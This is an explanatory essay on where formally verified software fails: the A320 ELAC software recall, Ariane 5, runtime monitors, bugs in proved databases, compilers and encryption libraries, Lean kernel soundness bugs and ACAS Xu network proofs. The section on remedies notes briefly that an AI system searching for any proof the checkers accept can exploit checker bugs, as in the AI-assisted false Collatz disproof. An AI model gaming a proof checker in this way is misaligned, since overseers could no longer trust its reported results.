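On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. According to the NTSB's account, reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database, the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

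The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds. One of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which send commands to the elevators, soon became the suspected cause. The airline's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, listed ELAC 2, and mechanics replaced that computer.

The suspected software version, L104, was meant as an improvement, like the A330's 1.2-second hold. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists L104 under better availability of "flight envelope protection", the functions that stop an aircraft from stalling or flying too fast. It was part of a programme that Airbus set up to bring the safety features of older models closer to those of its newer A350.

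On 28 November Airbus instructed airlines to replace L104 with an earlier version, L103+, before the next flight. The European and American regulators made this compulsory the same day. Airbus said about 6,000 jets were affected, more than half the world's A320 family, according to *Europe’s Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident*, a Reuters report published by CTV News. Most of the affected jets needed only the software change, though more than 1,000 might also need different hardware. About 3,000 A320-family jets were in the air when the order went out.

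The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the repair would take three hours and cost $255 in labour for each of the roughly 550 American aircraft that might need it. By the following Monday, fewer than 100 jets worldwide were still waiting for the repair, according to Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified*.

### Radiation and what investigators have established

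Airbus (2025) announced that, according to its analysis of the incident, intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. In its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus specified that one type of computer, the ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104, but not when it ran any earlier version. The official documents are less definite about the cause.

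The earliest public clue came from a notification by American investigators, which the French accident bureau (BEA) published in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The latest official text is *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, which the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) issued in July 2026.

| Date | Document | What it gives as the explanation |
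|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | American notification, in the BEA notice | The dive probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other |
| 28 November 2025 | Airbus alert | L104 on the ELAC B is vulnerable to solar flares |
| 29 January 2026 | NTSB preliminary report, in NTSB Reports | Airbus's early assessment found a concern with the ELAC's software design, a "possible contributing factor" |
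| 8 July 2026 | EASA directive | Airbus's early assessment found a malfunction of the ELAC, a "possible contributing factor" |

Of the documents in this list, only Airbus's mention radiation. The NTSB repeats Airbus's concern about the software but does not endorse a cause, and its investigation remains open. EASA's July directive keeps the ban on L104 and allows airlines to install approved successors to L103+, but it adds nothing about why the aircraft dived.

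The radiation explanation is physically possible. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer chip, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. In a 16-bit integer, one flip can change the value by 16,384. But in *Expert comment*, Ryden and Dyer (2025), radiation specialists at the University of Surrey, were puzzled by the word "intense", because radiation at cruising altitude was normal on 30 October. A solar event briefly raised it almost tenfold on 11 November, nearly two weeks after the incident. In the Space.com article *Struck by a cosmic ray*, Dyer instead suggested a cosmic ray from outside the solar system, which can strike on any day.

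If Dyer is right, conditions that day were within the range that airliner designers have to expect. S had changed when L104 replaced its predecessor, while E had stayed the same. If the failure required a solar flare, E was false, but no flare occurred that day. If radiation was involved at all, the evidence so far fits a change in the software better than unusual conditions.

New software could make a computer more sensitive to particles because some of the protection against them can be in the software itself. Daniels (2026), an engineer who helped write DO-178C, explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that airliners rarely use radiation-hardened chips, because these are bigger, heavier and slower. Airliners rely mostly on redundancy, in which several channels do the same calculation and outvote one that has gone wrong. Memory can correct some of its own errors, but that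 does not protect a value while it is inside the processor. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and colleagues added a defence in software by storing three copies of each critical value, one with all its bits inverted. If a particle damaged one copy, the program could restore it from the other two.

Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that no other channel cross-checked and that the program did not protect its critical data well enough. Daniels presents this as a guess, but it would explain how a software update could remove protection against a hardware fault. Daniels is also surprised that an upset came so soon after the release, and infers that bit flips are fairly common and that most avionics cope with them.

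Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computer. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that they allege JetBlue knew of a recurring fault when one ELAC took over from another. Their lawyers attribute this explanation to French experts and present it as an alternative to the radiation theory. But the French notice only relayed preliminary American data, and both explanations could be true, since corrupted data might have caused the switch between computers. Thales told Reuters that its computer met Airbus's specifications and that others were responsible for the software behind the function in question.

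L104 counts as "certified", but the published accounts do not show whether Airbus used formal methods on it, so the incident is not evidence that a proof failed. Even a complete proof of the source code would not have ruled out this fault, because such proofs normally assume that a variable keeps its value until the program changes it, and a single flipped bit makes that assumption false.

### Checking again after a change

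The obvious remedy is to repeat the verification whenever something changes. For program code, this can take little effort if the proof runs automatically. *Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n* (Chudnov et al., 2018) describes a tool that reruns the proofs for s2n, Amazon's software for encrypting internet connections, each time a programmer changes the code. The Remote Agent analysts had no such tool to check the loop that somebody added later.

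The code that failed on Ariane 5 had not been edited, so rerunning proofs after every edit would not have prevented the failure. The rocket's trajectory had changed, and programming tools do not track that. The Ariane board therefore recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and comparing these assumptions with the conditions of use. DO-178B already had a similar rule for airliners, which required developers to reassess existing software before installing it in a different aircraft.

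This works only if someone notices that an assumption belongs on the list. The assumption that the horizontal bias stays below 32,768 is easy to compare with a new trajectory once it is written down. The assumption that no particle will corrupt a value is easier to miss, because it would never appear in the code and a programmer adding a function might not realise that an older function relied on a cross-check that the new one lacks.

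Repeated checks that depend on people and flight tests also cost money, which gives everyone a reason to put off changes. Airlines may avoid even an update that the manufacturer has released. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that bugs had led U.S. airlines to stay with older versions of the 737 MAX's flight management software, which handles navigation and is separate from MCAS. *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that the FAA decided one of those problems was not a safety hazard.

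Staying with an old version is reasonable if it has worked on the same aircraft in the same conditions. Going back to L103+ was therefore a quick way to make the A320s safe, although it gave up whatever protection L104 had added. Ariane 5's designers had less justification for keeping their old software, because its good record was on a different rocket.

### What a runtime monitor has to assume

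Re-verification cannot cover a change that nobody notices. A runtime monitor, which Rushby proposed as a defence against wrong requirements, can also check whether the environment assumptions hold. In the two-car example, the rear car could measure how hard the front car is braking. A reading of 10 m/s² would show that B was too low. The rear car could then brake at 8 m/s² instead of the promised 4 m/s² and, even with its one-second reaction time, stop about 25 metres behind the front car.

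*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes Simplex, an architecture built on this idea. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple, thoroughly understood one stands by. Switching logic hands control to the simple controller while it can still recover the system. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate main flight controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. Simplex makes verification much easier because engineers can concentrate their proofs on the simple controller and the switch, and use almost any complex controller.

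The guarantee then depends on the monitor's own assumptions about its environment (E). The rear car's monitor has to detect the car ahead and measure its distance and speed. If the radar overestimates the gap by five metres, the monitor will accept an actual gap of 51.5 metres as safe when the formula requires 56.5. If the radar misses the car altogether, the monitor will not detect a violation. Adding a radar of a different make would help, since a second copy of the same one might miss the same car.

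When a monitor raises an alarm, the system also needs a safe response and enough time to carry it out. A car can usually stop, though stopping for a false alarm on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers must provide another controller that can take over.

Each of Ariane 5's inertial units had an error handler that served as a kind of monitor, and its response destroyed the rocket. When the conversion failed, the handler detected the fault, reported it and shut down the processor, as its specification required. This would have been sensible if a chip had broken, because the standby unit could have taken over. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which seldom affect two units at once, but not for a fault in the software that both units shared. The board thought the units could have kept supplying their best estimates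 of the rocket's attitude, which might have saved the flight, since the calculation that failed was no longer needed.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the monitor from the proof itself. They start with a model and a proof that the controller is safe in it, then deduce the conditions that measured values must satisfy if the real system is behaving like the model. If the controller chooses a command that violates these conditions, the monitor can substitute a safe one before the command takes effect. The monitor has less control over the surroundings. By the time measurements show that the car ahead is braking at 10 m/s², the braking has already begun, and the original proof no longer covers what follows.

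The fallback's success then depends on how much spare capacity the designers left. The rear car in the example could recover because its following distance was calculated for braking at 4 m/s², and it could brake at 8. If the distance had been calculated for 8, the formula would have allowed the car to follow at about 26 metres, and it would have had no stronger braking left when the monitor detected the false assumption.

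## Unverified surrounding code, wrong proofs and faulty proof checkers

Few of the failures so far involved proved software, so the best evidence of what a proof can miss comes from other proved programs: databases, a compiler, a compression program and encryption libraries. Hardly any of this software steers a machine, but its code and proofs are public, so researchers can spend months looking for faults and trace each one to a particular line. This evidence shows where the faults in proved software tend to be, but not how often a proved flight controller would fail, because none of these programs is a flight controller.

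### The code around the proof

In a database, the proof usually covers the logic that keeps copies of the data consistent, but not the code that receives requests over a network and saves records to disk. The proof assumes, for example, that a message arrives once or that a saved record is complete. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) call this code the *shim layer* and include it in the trusted base, along with the specification and the scripts that start the proof checker.

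"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Two of them, IronFleet and Verdi, keep copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. The third, Chapar, is a data store designed to provide causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing the servers, duplicating network packets and making disk operations fail, and found 16 bugs.

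| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build script reported success after the prover had crashed |
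| Protocols for keeping the servers consistent | 0 | – |

The protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the team had searched specifically for mistakes in them. In a year of bug reports from four mature systems without proofs, they found that 12 of 555 bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the total bug counts, since the unproven systems are far larger and have many more users, but the difference in protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked.

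Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made a server crash or hang. Neither Verdi's developers nor Chapar's had tried to prove that the servers would keep responding, and a crashed server gives no wrong answers. One of these crashes came from code that Verdi's tools had generated from its verified part. A function called itself once for every missing log entry, so it ran out of memory when a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The proof assumed a machine with unlimited memory, on which the function would have produced the right list.

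IronFleet's server ignored repeated requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A later programmer could therefore have broken the protection without any warning from the checker. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the promised guarantee differently. They added a comment to the source code saying so.

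The fault in the build script was more serious. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The script stopped reading the output at a line that reported no errors, just before the message that the prover had crashed. It therefore reported any program as verified, including one that asserted a false statement.

Fonseca and colleagues explain that the bugs clustered outside the proofs because a single mistake is enough to break unverified code. Verified code can violate a proved property only if another mistake in the specification or the tools happens to hide the mistake in the code. The shim layer is only a few hundred lines long, but it has no proof to catch its mistakes.

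### A compiler and a compression program

Tests of CompCert had shown the same pattern in 2011. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves like the source code, though the proof leaves out some stages at either end of the compiler. The tool Csmith tested it by generating random C programs, compiling each with several compilers and comparing the results. Csmith's developers reported 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and Fonseca and colleagues count 11 of these in CompCert.

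One bug made CompCert mishandle a comparison with −1, so a compiled function returned 0 instead of 1. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads the source code before the proved part of the compiler runs. Two more came from CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, caught those two.

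CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. Csmith's developers tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no program that it compiled wrongly. Every other compiler they tested compiled some programs wrongly and had bugs in its optimisation stages, where CompCert had proofs and no known bugs.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar test in 2026. Its subject was lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, but other proofs cover the compression format.

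The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent attacking the program would not learn that it was verified and give up early. The agent used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on a huge number of altered inputs to try to make it fail. It found no memory fault in the verified code in 105,823,818 runs over about 19 hours, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

The first was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. To make room for an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n was 2^64 − 1, the largest number the runtime could hold, the sum wrapped round to 23. Unlike on Ariane 5, no error handler detected the overflow, so the runtime read the file into a space of about 23 bytes and overwrote the memory after it. A 156-byte ZIP file that declared a false size could trigger this.

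The second bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. The code tried to reserve as much memory as the file specified, without checking that amount against the file's real size, and crashed. The standard unzip program makes this check.

The Lean language probably contributed as much as the proofs to the clean result for the verified code. The tools mainly checked for memory faults, and Lean prevents most of these even in code without theorems. Comparing lean-zip's output with another compression program's would have tested the theorems better.

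### The dispute over libcrux

In all these cases except IronFleet's broken build script, the proof covered what its developers said it covered. Critics of libcrux, a library of encryption routines from the company Cryspen, say that its developers claimed more than they had proved. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code without proofs. One of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and another let a counter pass its maximum and restart, so the library reused numbers that must never repeat. The other four were in the specifications and proofs.

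Cryspen replied when Kobeissi's list was still much shorter. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that the bugs then known were all in unverified code, and that this was the usual pattern. HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan had worked on, contains 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to different machines. Bhargavan also said that libcrux was young, that only some of its modules had proofs, and that the repository documented which ones.

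*We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, a rejoinder from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, describes three mistakes in modules that the documentation listed as fully verified. CE Labs is the firm's name for Cryspen. The simplest mistake is an error in rounding. To round a division to the nearest whole number, one adds half the divisor before dividing. The specification for compressing a number divides by 3,329 and correctly adds 1,664. The specification for decompressing it divides by a power of two, such as 16, but someone had copied the 1,664. Decompressing zero should give zero, but the specification gives 1,664 / 16 = 104.

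The second mistake was a missing step in the encryption specification. In both cases the program was correct and only the specification was wrong. The third mistake was a lemma (a small theorem used in a larger proof) stating that certain numbers between 0 and 4,095 all fit in a single bit.

Any proof checker should have rejected the lemma, but the checker never examined it. The project's default settings made the checker accept slow modules without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that changed this. Another setting exempted the proof connecting the encryption code to its specification from checking.

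In the two specification errors, the code and the specification disagreed, so nobody could have finished a proof that they matched, and trying to would have exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software argues that even finished proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong mathematics, but that can't be right for these two errors.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since one sells verified software and the other sells audits. Bhargavan's general point is sound, because nine of the thirteen bugs were in unverified code. But the two specification errors dated from August 2024, so Bhargavan's statement that nobody had found a bug in the verified code was accurate at the time only if nobody had yet looked. Libcrux counts as "partly checked", and its documentation should have made that clearer.

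### Priority inversion and a flawed proof

A complete, published and widely trusted proof can also be wrong. One example concerns the remedy for a fault in Mars Pathfinder, an American spacecraft whose computer kept resetting itself after it landed on Mars in 1997. In *What really happened on Mars?*, Reeves (1997), who led the spacecraft's software team, explains the cause.

Pathfinder's operating system gave each task a priority and ran the highest-priority task that was ready. If a low-priority task holds a lock that a high-priority task needs, the high-priority task has to wait, usually for a moment. But a medium-priority task that doesn't need the lock may interrupt the low-priority one, and the high-priority task then has to wait for the medium-priority one as well, however long it runs. This is called *priority inversion*.

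On Pathfinder, the unimportant task collected weather data, and the urgent one distributed data from the spacecraft's instruments and other devices. Another task checked eight times a second that the distribution had finished, and if it hadn't, the computer reset itself. The reset preserved the data already collected but delayed the rest of the day's activities until the next day.

The team reproduced the fault on Earth in less than 18 hours. They fixed it with *priority inheritance*, in which a task that holds a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock, so medium-priority tasks cannot interrupt it. The operating system offered this as an option, but its maker had left it off for this lock to save time, and the Pathfinder team had not noticed. Turning it on also changed many other locks, so the team tested the change extensively before sending it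 to Mars.

Pathfinder's engineers had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it, and they had never tested at data rates as high as those on Mars. The software counts at most as "certified", since Reeves describes tests but no proofs.

*Priority Inheritance Protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990) defined the remedy, priority inheritance, seven years before Pathfinder's resets and included a proof that it limits how long an urgent task can wait. The definition contains a mistake, but the mistake did not cause the resets, which happened because priority inheritance was switched off.

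The mistake concerns a task that holds two nested locks. Under the definition, a task that releases a lock "resumes the priority it had" when it took that lock. The table traces three tasks, named Low, Medium and High after their normal priorities.

| Step | What happens | Low's priority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low takes lock A, then lock B | Low |
| 2 | High needs lock A and has to wait | High, by inheritance |
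| 3 | Low releases lock B and goes back to the priority it had when it took B | Low |
| 4 | Medium interrupts Low, which still holds lock A | Low |
| 5 | High waits for Medium to finish | Low |

Priority inheritance was supposed to prevent step 5. Sha and colleagues mention in a footnote that a more urgent task could interrupt at this point while the first task still holds its outer lock, but they do not consider that a third task may be waiting for that lock.

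The sentences just before this rule correctly state that a task inside a critical section runs at the highest priority of any task it is blocking, which would keep Low's priority high until it releases lock A. The definition therefore contradicts itself, and the proof uses only the correct part. Its first lemma is that a less urgent task can block a more urgent one only while inside a critical section. In step 5, Medium delays High without being in one, which contradicts the lemma.

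Other researchers later noticed the problem, but at least five textbooks had repeated the wrong rule. Under the correct rule, a task that releases a lock drops to the highest priority among the tasks still waiting for its other locks, or to its own priority if that is higher. The corrected protocol now has a machine-checked proof in Isabelle. A proof assistant would have forced the original authors to choose between their two rules, because it cannot work from a contradictory description as a sympathetic reader can.

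### A timing guarantee for cars

A mistake in a calculation used by carmakers went uncorrected for even longer. The electronic units in a car, such as the engine controller and the brake-light switch, exchange messages over a shared cable called CAN (Controller Area Network). If several messages are waiting, the most urgent goes first, but no message can interrupt one that has already started.

In 1994 Burns and other researchers published a way to calculate the longest time that any message could take on a Controller Area Network (CAN), which let engineers guarantee deadlines in advance. Carmakers had typically used only 30 or 40% of the network's capacity and relied on extensive testing, but with the calculation they could use about 80%. *Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis* (Davis, Burns and colleagues, 2007) showed that the calculation could give false guarantees.

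Their counterexample has three messages that each take 1 millisecond to send. Message A is the most urgent and recurs every 2.5 milliseconds. Messages B and C recur every 3.5 milliseconds and must arrive within 3.25 milliseconds. C is the least urgent. All three are ready at time zero.

| Time in milliseconds | Message on the cable | Messages still waiting at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | First A | First B, first C |
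| 1–2 | First B | First C |
| 2–3 | First C | None |
| 3–4 | Second A | None |
| 4–5 | Second B | Second C |
| 5–6 | Third A | Second C |
| 6–7 | Second C | None |

The first C arrived after 3 milliseconds, which the old method took to be the worst case. But while it was using the cable, the second A became ready and had to wait, which delayed the messages after it. The second C was ready at 3.5 milliseconds and arrived at 7, so it took 3.5 milliseconds and missed its deadline.

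A simple check would have revealed the mistake. If B and C recur every 3.25 milliseconds instead of 3.5, the three messages need more than 100% of the cable's capacity, so some must be late. The messages still passed the old method's test. More than 200 papers had cited the work by then.

The cars were probably safe. Davis and colleagues found that the old method gives the right answer for any message if some less urgent message is at least as long, which is common in practice. Engineers also usually left room for transmission errors, and that margin was large enough to cover the mistake when no such errors occurred. The main commercial tool had always made a more cautious assumption, so its guarantees were valid. A car network designed with the 1994 method would count as "partly checked", because the analysis covers a model of message timing but none of the software that sends the messages.

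Engineers used the proof as a reason to load the cable more heavily and to rely less on testing, so a mistake in it mattered more than a mistake in an academic exercise would have. But margins they had added for other reasons protected them.

### The false proofs in Lean

Machine-checked proofs should avoid mistakes like these, which human reviewers can miss when they are tired or trust the author, but they depend on the checker being correct. In Lean, a relatively small program called the *kernel* checks every finished proof. Bugs in the tools that help people or AI systems write proofs do no harm as long as the kernel rejects bad results. A kernel is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Accepting even one such proof makes every statement provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

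On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported the bug.

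skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' explanation at length. When the kernel processed a certain elaborate kind of definition, it replaced part of it with a simpler version of its own. An ingredient that the definition never used disappeared in the process, so the kernel never checked it, and a nonsensical expression could hide there. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression. A false proof therefore needed a program that handed the definition directly to the kernel. The mistake was in the kernel's code, and the logic that Lean is based on was not at fault.

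The disproof also passed an older version of nanoda, a separate checker that another programmer had written in a different language. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but this version had an unrelated one that made it wrongly accept the expression hidden from the kernel. Someone else had reported nanoda's bug, and its developer had fixed it, a week before the report on Lean's. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report.

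The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. They released it in version 4.32.2 and advised anyone who must guard against dishonest proofs to update nanoda too (Lean, 2026). Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the bug to prove that 0 = 1 with every kernel check switched on, and recommended rechecking existing proofs with the repaired kernel. The American government's vulnerability database has since listed the bug (NVD, *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*).

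A week earlier, according to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin had found another soundness bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, though only a hostile program running alongside the kernel could exploit it. Such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The notes to version 4.33.0, from Lean (2026), list five soundness bugs, including these two. Two of the five could get past the procedure that the developers recommended for untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an outside checker.

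In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported a mismatch in Lean between a function's logical definition, which proofs refer to, and its compiled code, which runs when someone uses the function. The function, described in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, cuts a piece out of a text. For a position extremely far beyond the end of the text, the definition gave an empty result but the compiled code returned the whole text. The company's researchers combined the two answers to derive a contradiction, and from it a one-page "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

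| | Kernel bug of July | Mismatch of September |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The kernel skipped a check | Compiled code disagreed with its logical definition |
| What a false proof required | Sending a specially built definition directly to the kernel | Letting the result of compiled code count as part of a proof |
| Whether Lean's list of a proof's assumptions gave it away | No | Yes, the list included an extra assumption |
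| Time from report to fix | One hour | Three hours for a related memory fault, five days for the mismatch |

Mathematicians can avoid the September problem by refusing proofs that use that extra assumption. The problem is harder for people who write software in Lean, because a proof about a program uses the logical definitions, but the computer runs the compiled code. A sound proof could therefore have described something the program did not do. The level-crossing example had the same fault because its compiler dropped an instruction.

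### How far the remedies go

A second proof checker protects well against accidents, because an honest author's mistake is very unlikely to trigger unrelated bugs in two programs at once. It protects less well against someone trying to cheat, or an AI system searching for anything the checkers will accept, because either can look for a proof that exploits a bug in each checker. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture shows that this can happen. Brossard treats it as evidence that an independent check was not enough, which is true of the week-old version of nanoda but not of the current one.

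The checkers also have to be independent of one another. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. The two channels of the flight control computer on Qantas flight 72 had failed together for a similar reason.

A smaller kernel has less code that could contain a bug. At least three of the changes in version 4.33.0 concern the one elaborate kind of definition that made the July bug possible, which suggests that leaving such features out of a kernel would help. Some other part of the system would then have to translate those definitions into simpler ones, making the system somewhat slower and less convenient to use. Even a perfect kernel would not have helped IronFleet, because its build script ignored the prover's crash. To catch such failures, Fonseca and colleagues recommend occasionally giving the tools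 a false statement and checking that they reject it, which takes little effort.

The clearest advantage of machine-checked proofs is that once a proof checker's kernel is repaired, a computer can recheck the old proofs without anyone having to understand them. Correcting the CAN analysis, by contrast, took 13 years and required someone to doubt a widely cited result. But people are tempted to skip checks that take hours, which is why libcrux's false lemma went undetected.

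Users also need to know what a proof covers. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified encryption code and found the same types of failure in both, but Amazon's developers documented the limits of their proofs systematically and ran the proofs automatically. A written statement of scope can go out of date, as libcrux's did. Its status page listed a module as fully verified, but a comment at the top of the module's file contradicted this. Generating the statement from a record of what the checker checked would be safer.

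An accurate statement of scope also helps testers decide where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built tests only for the specifications, the tools and the connecting code, leaving out the proved parts. The tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

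## Neural-network controllers with proved properties

A neural network contains very little code to prove right or wrong. The program multiplies numbers, adds them up and repeats this layer by layer. One network steers left where another steers right because their *weights* differ. These are the thousands or billions of numbers a network multiplies by, and training sets them automatically from examples. Nobody can tell by reading the weights what the network will do with an unfamiliar input.

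Once training is over, though, the weights stay fixed and the network is an ordinary mathematical function, f. Researchers can then try to prove statements of the form

for every input x in region D, the output f(x) lies in region P

For a collision-avoidance network, D might be the set of inputs in which another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and approaching, and P might be that the network does not advise "carry on". The proof covers all the infinitely many inputs in D but none outside it.

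### A proof by hand

Most of the networks that researchers verify are built from *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The tool that made proofs about such networks practical came from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, and their example has one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

a = max(0, x)

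b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The quickest method carries the limits on x through the network. It finds that a and b are each between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because it allows a and b to both be 1, although no single x makes both of them positive.

The remedy is to split the region according to whether the first ReLU is passing its input on:

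| Case | a | b | y | Limits on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x | 0 to 1 |
| x from −1 to 0 | 0 | −x | −x | 0 to 1 |

Within each case the network is a straight line, so the limits are exact. The two cases cover every x in the region, which proves the property. (Katz and colleagues describe this network's output as always identical to its input. By their own equations that holds only if x isn't negative, since an input of −1 gives an output of 1.)

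Verifying a network with n ReLUs can require checking up to 2^n cases, a 91-digit number for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Practical tools therefore try to avoid checking most of these cases separately.

Reluplex tries to prove a property by searching for a counterexample. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate unknowns, temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU function, and repairs one violation at a time. For example, to test the false claim that y stays below 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1, Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and sets y to 0.5. The first ReLU then has to output 0.5, so its input and x must also be 0.5. The second ReLU receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. These values satisfy every constraint, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample, found without splitting any ReLU into its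 two cases. Reluplex splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the property holds.

### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

The main test case was ACAS Xu, experimental collision-avoidance software for drones. It does the same job as TCAS II on airliners but advises turns instead of climbs and descents. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes.

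Each network has 300 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the "intruder") and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft are at the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks runs.

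Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on nearly all of them.

| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
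| Intruder dead ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| Intruder dead ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone follows | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 network |
| Intruder far away (two versions) | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network each |
| Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right" | "Strong left" | Proved for 1 network |
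| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False |

The researchers later decided that the 35 failures in the second row were acceptable. The requirement was at fault, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score badly after a turn even if the intruder is far away. The failure in the last row was real, because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy there, and the plan was to retrain the network.

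The proofs were slow. The first row took four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits. Larger regions took much longer. Around one test point, Reluplex needed six seconds to prove that changing each input by up to 0.01 would not change the advice, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

The regions in the table are narrower than their descriptions suggest. "Dead ahead and approaching" means that the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder is flying at 960 or more. They close at over 1,900 feet per second, so at the same altitude they would meet in less than a second, and the drone can turn by at most three degrees per second. In the "near, approaching from the left" property, the aircraft are at the same altitude and 250 to 400 feet apart, which already counts as a near-collision. Proving that the networks don't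 give absurd advice in these regions is useful, but by then the advice can make little difference.

### From one output to a whole encounter

All ten properties concern a single output. In flight, the network runs every second, and each advice changes the drone's heading and therefore the next input. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" would never output "clear of conflict", so it would satisfy the third property in the table even as the drone flew almost straight at the intruder. To rule that out, the analysis has to include the aircraft's motion, as it did for the self-driving van Alice. Engineers call this *closed-loop* analysis because the output feeds back into the input.

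Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the same prototype networks prevent near-collisions over a whole encounter. They favored the software by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed commands immediately and exactly, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line.

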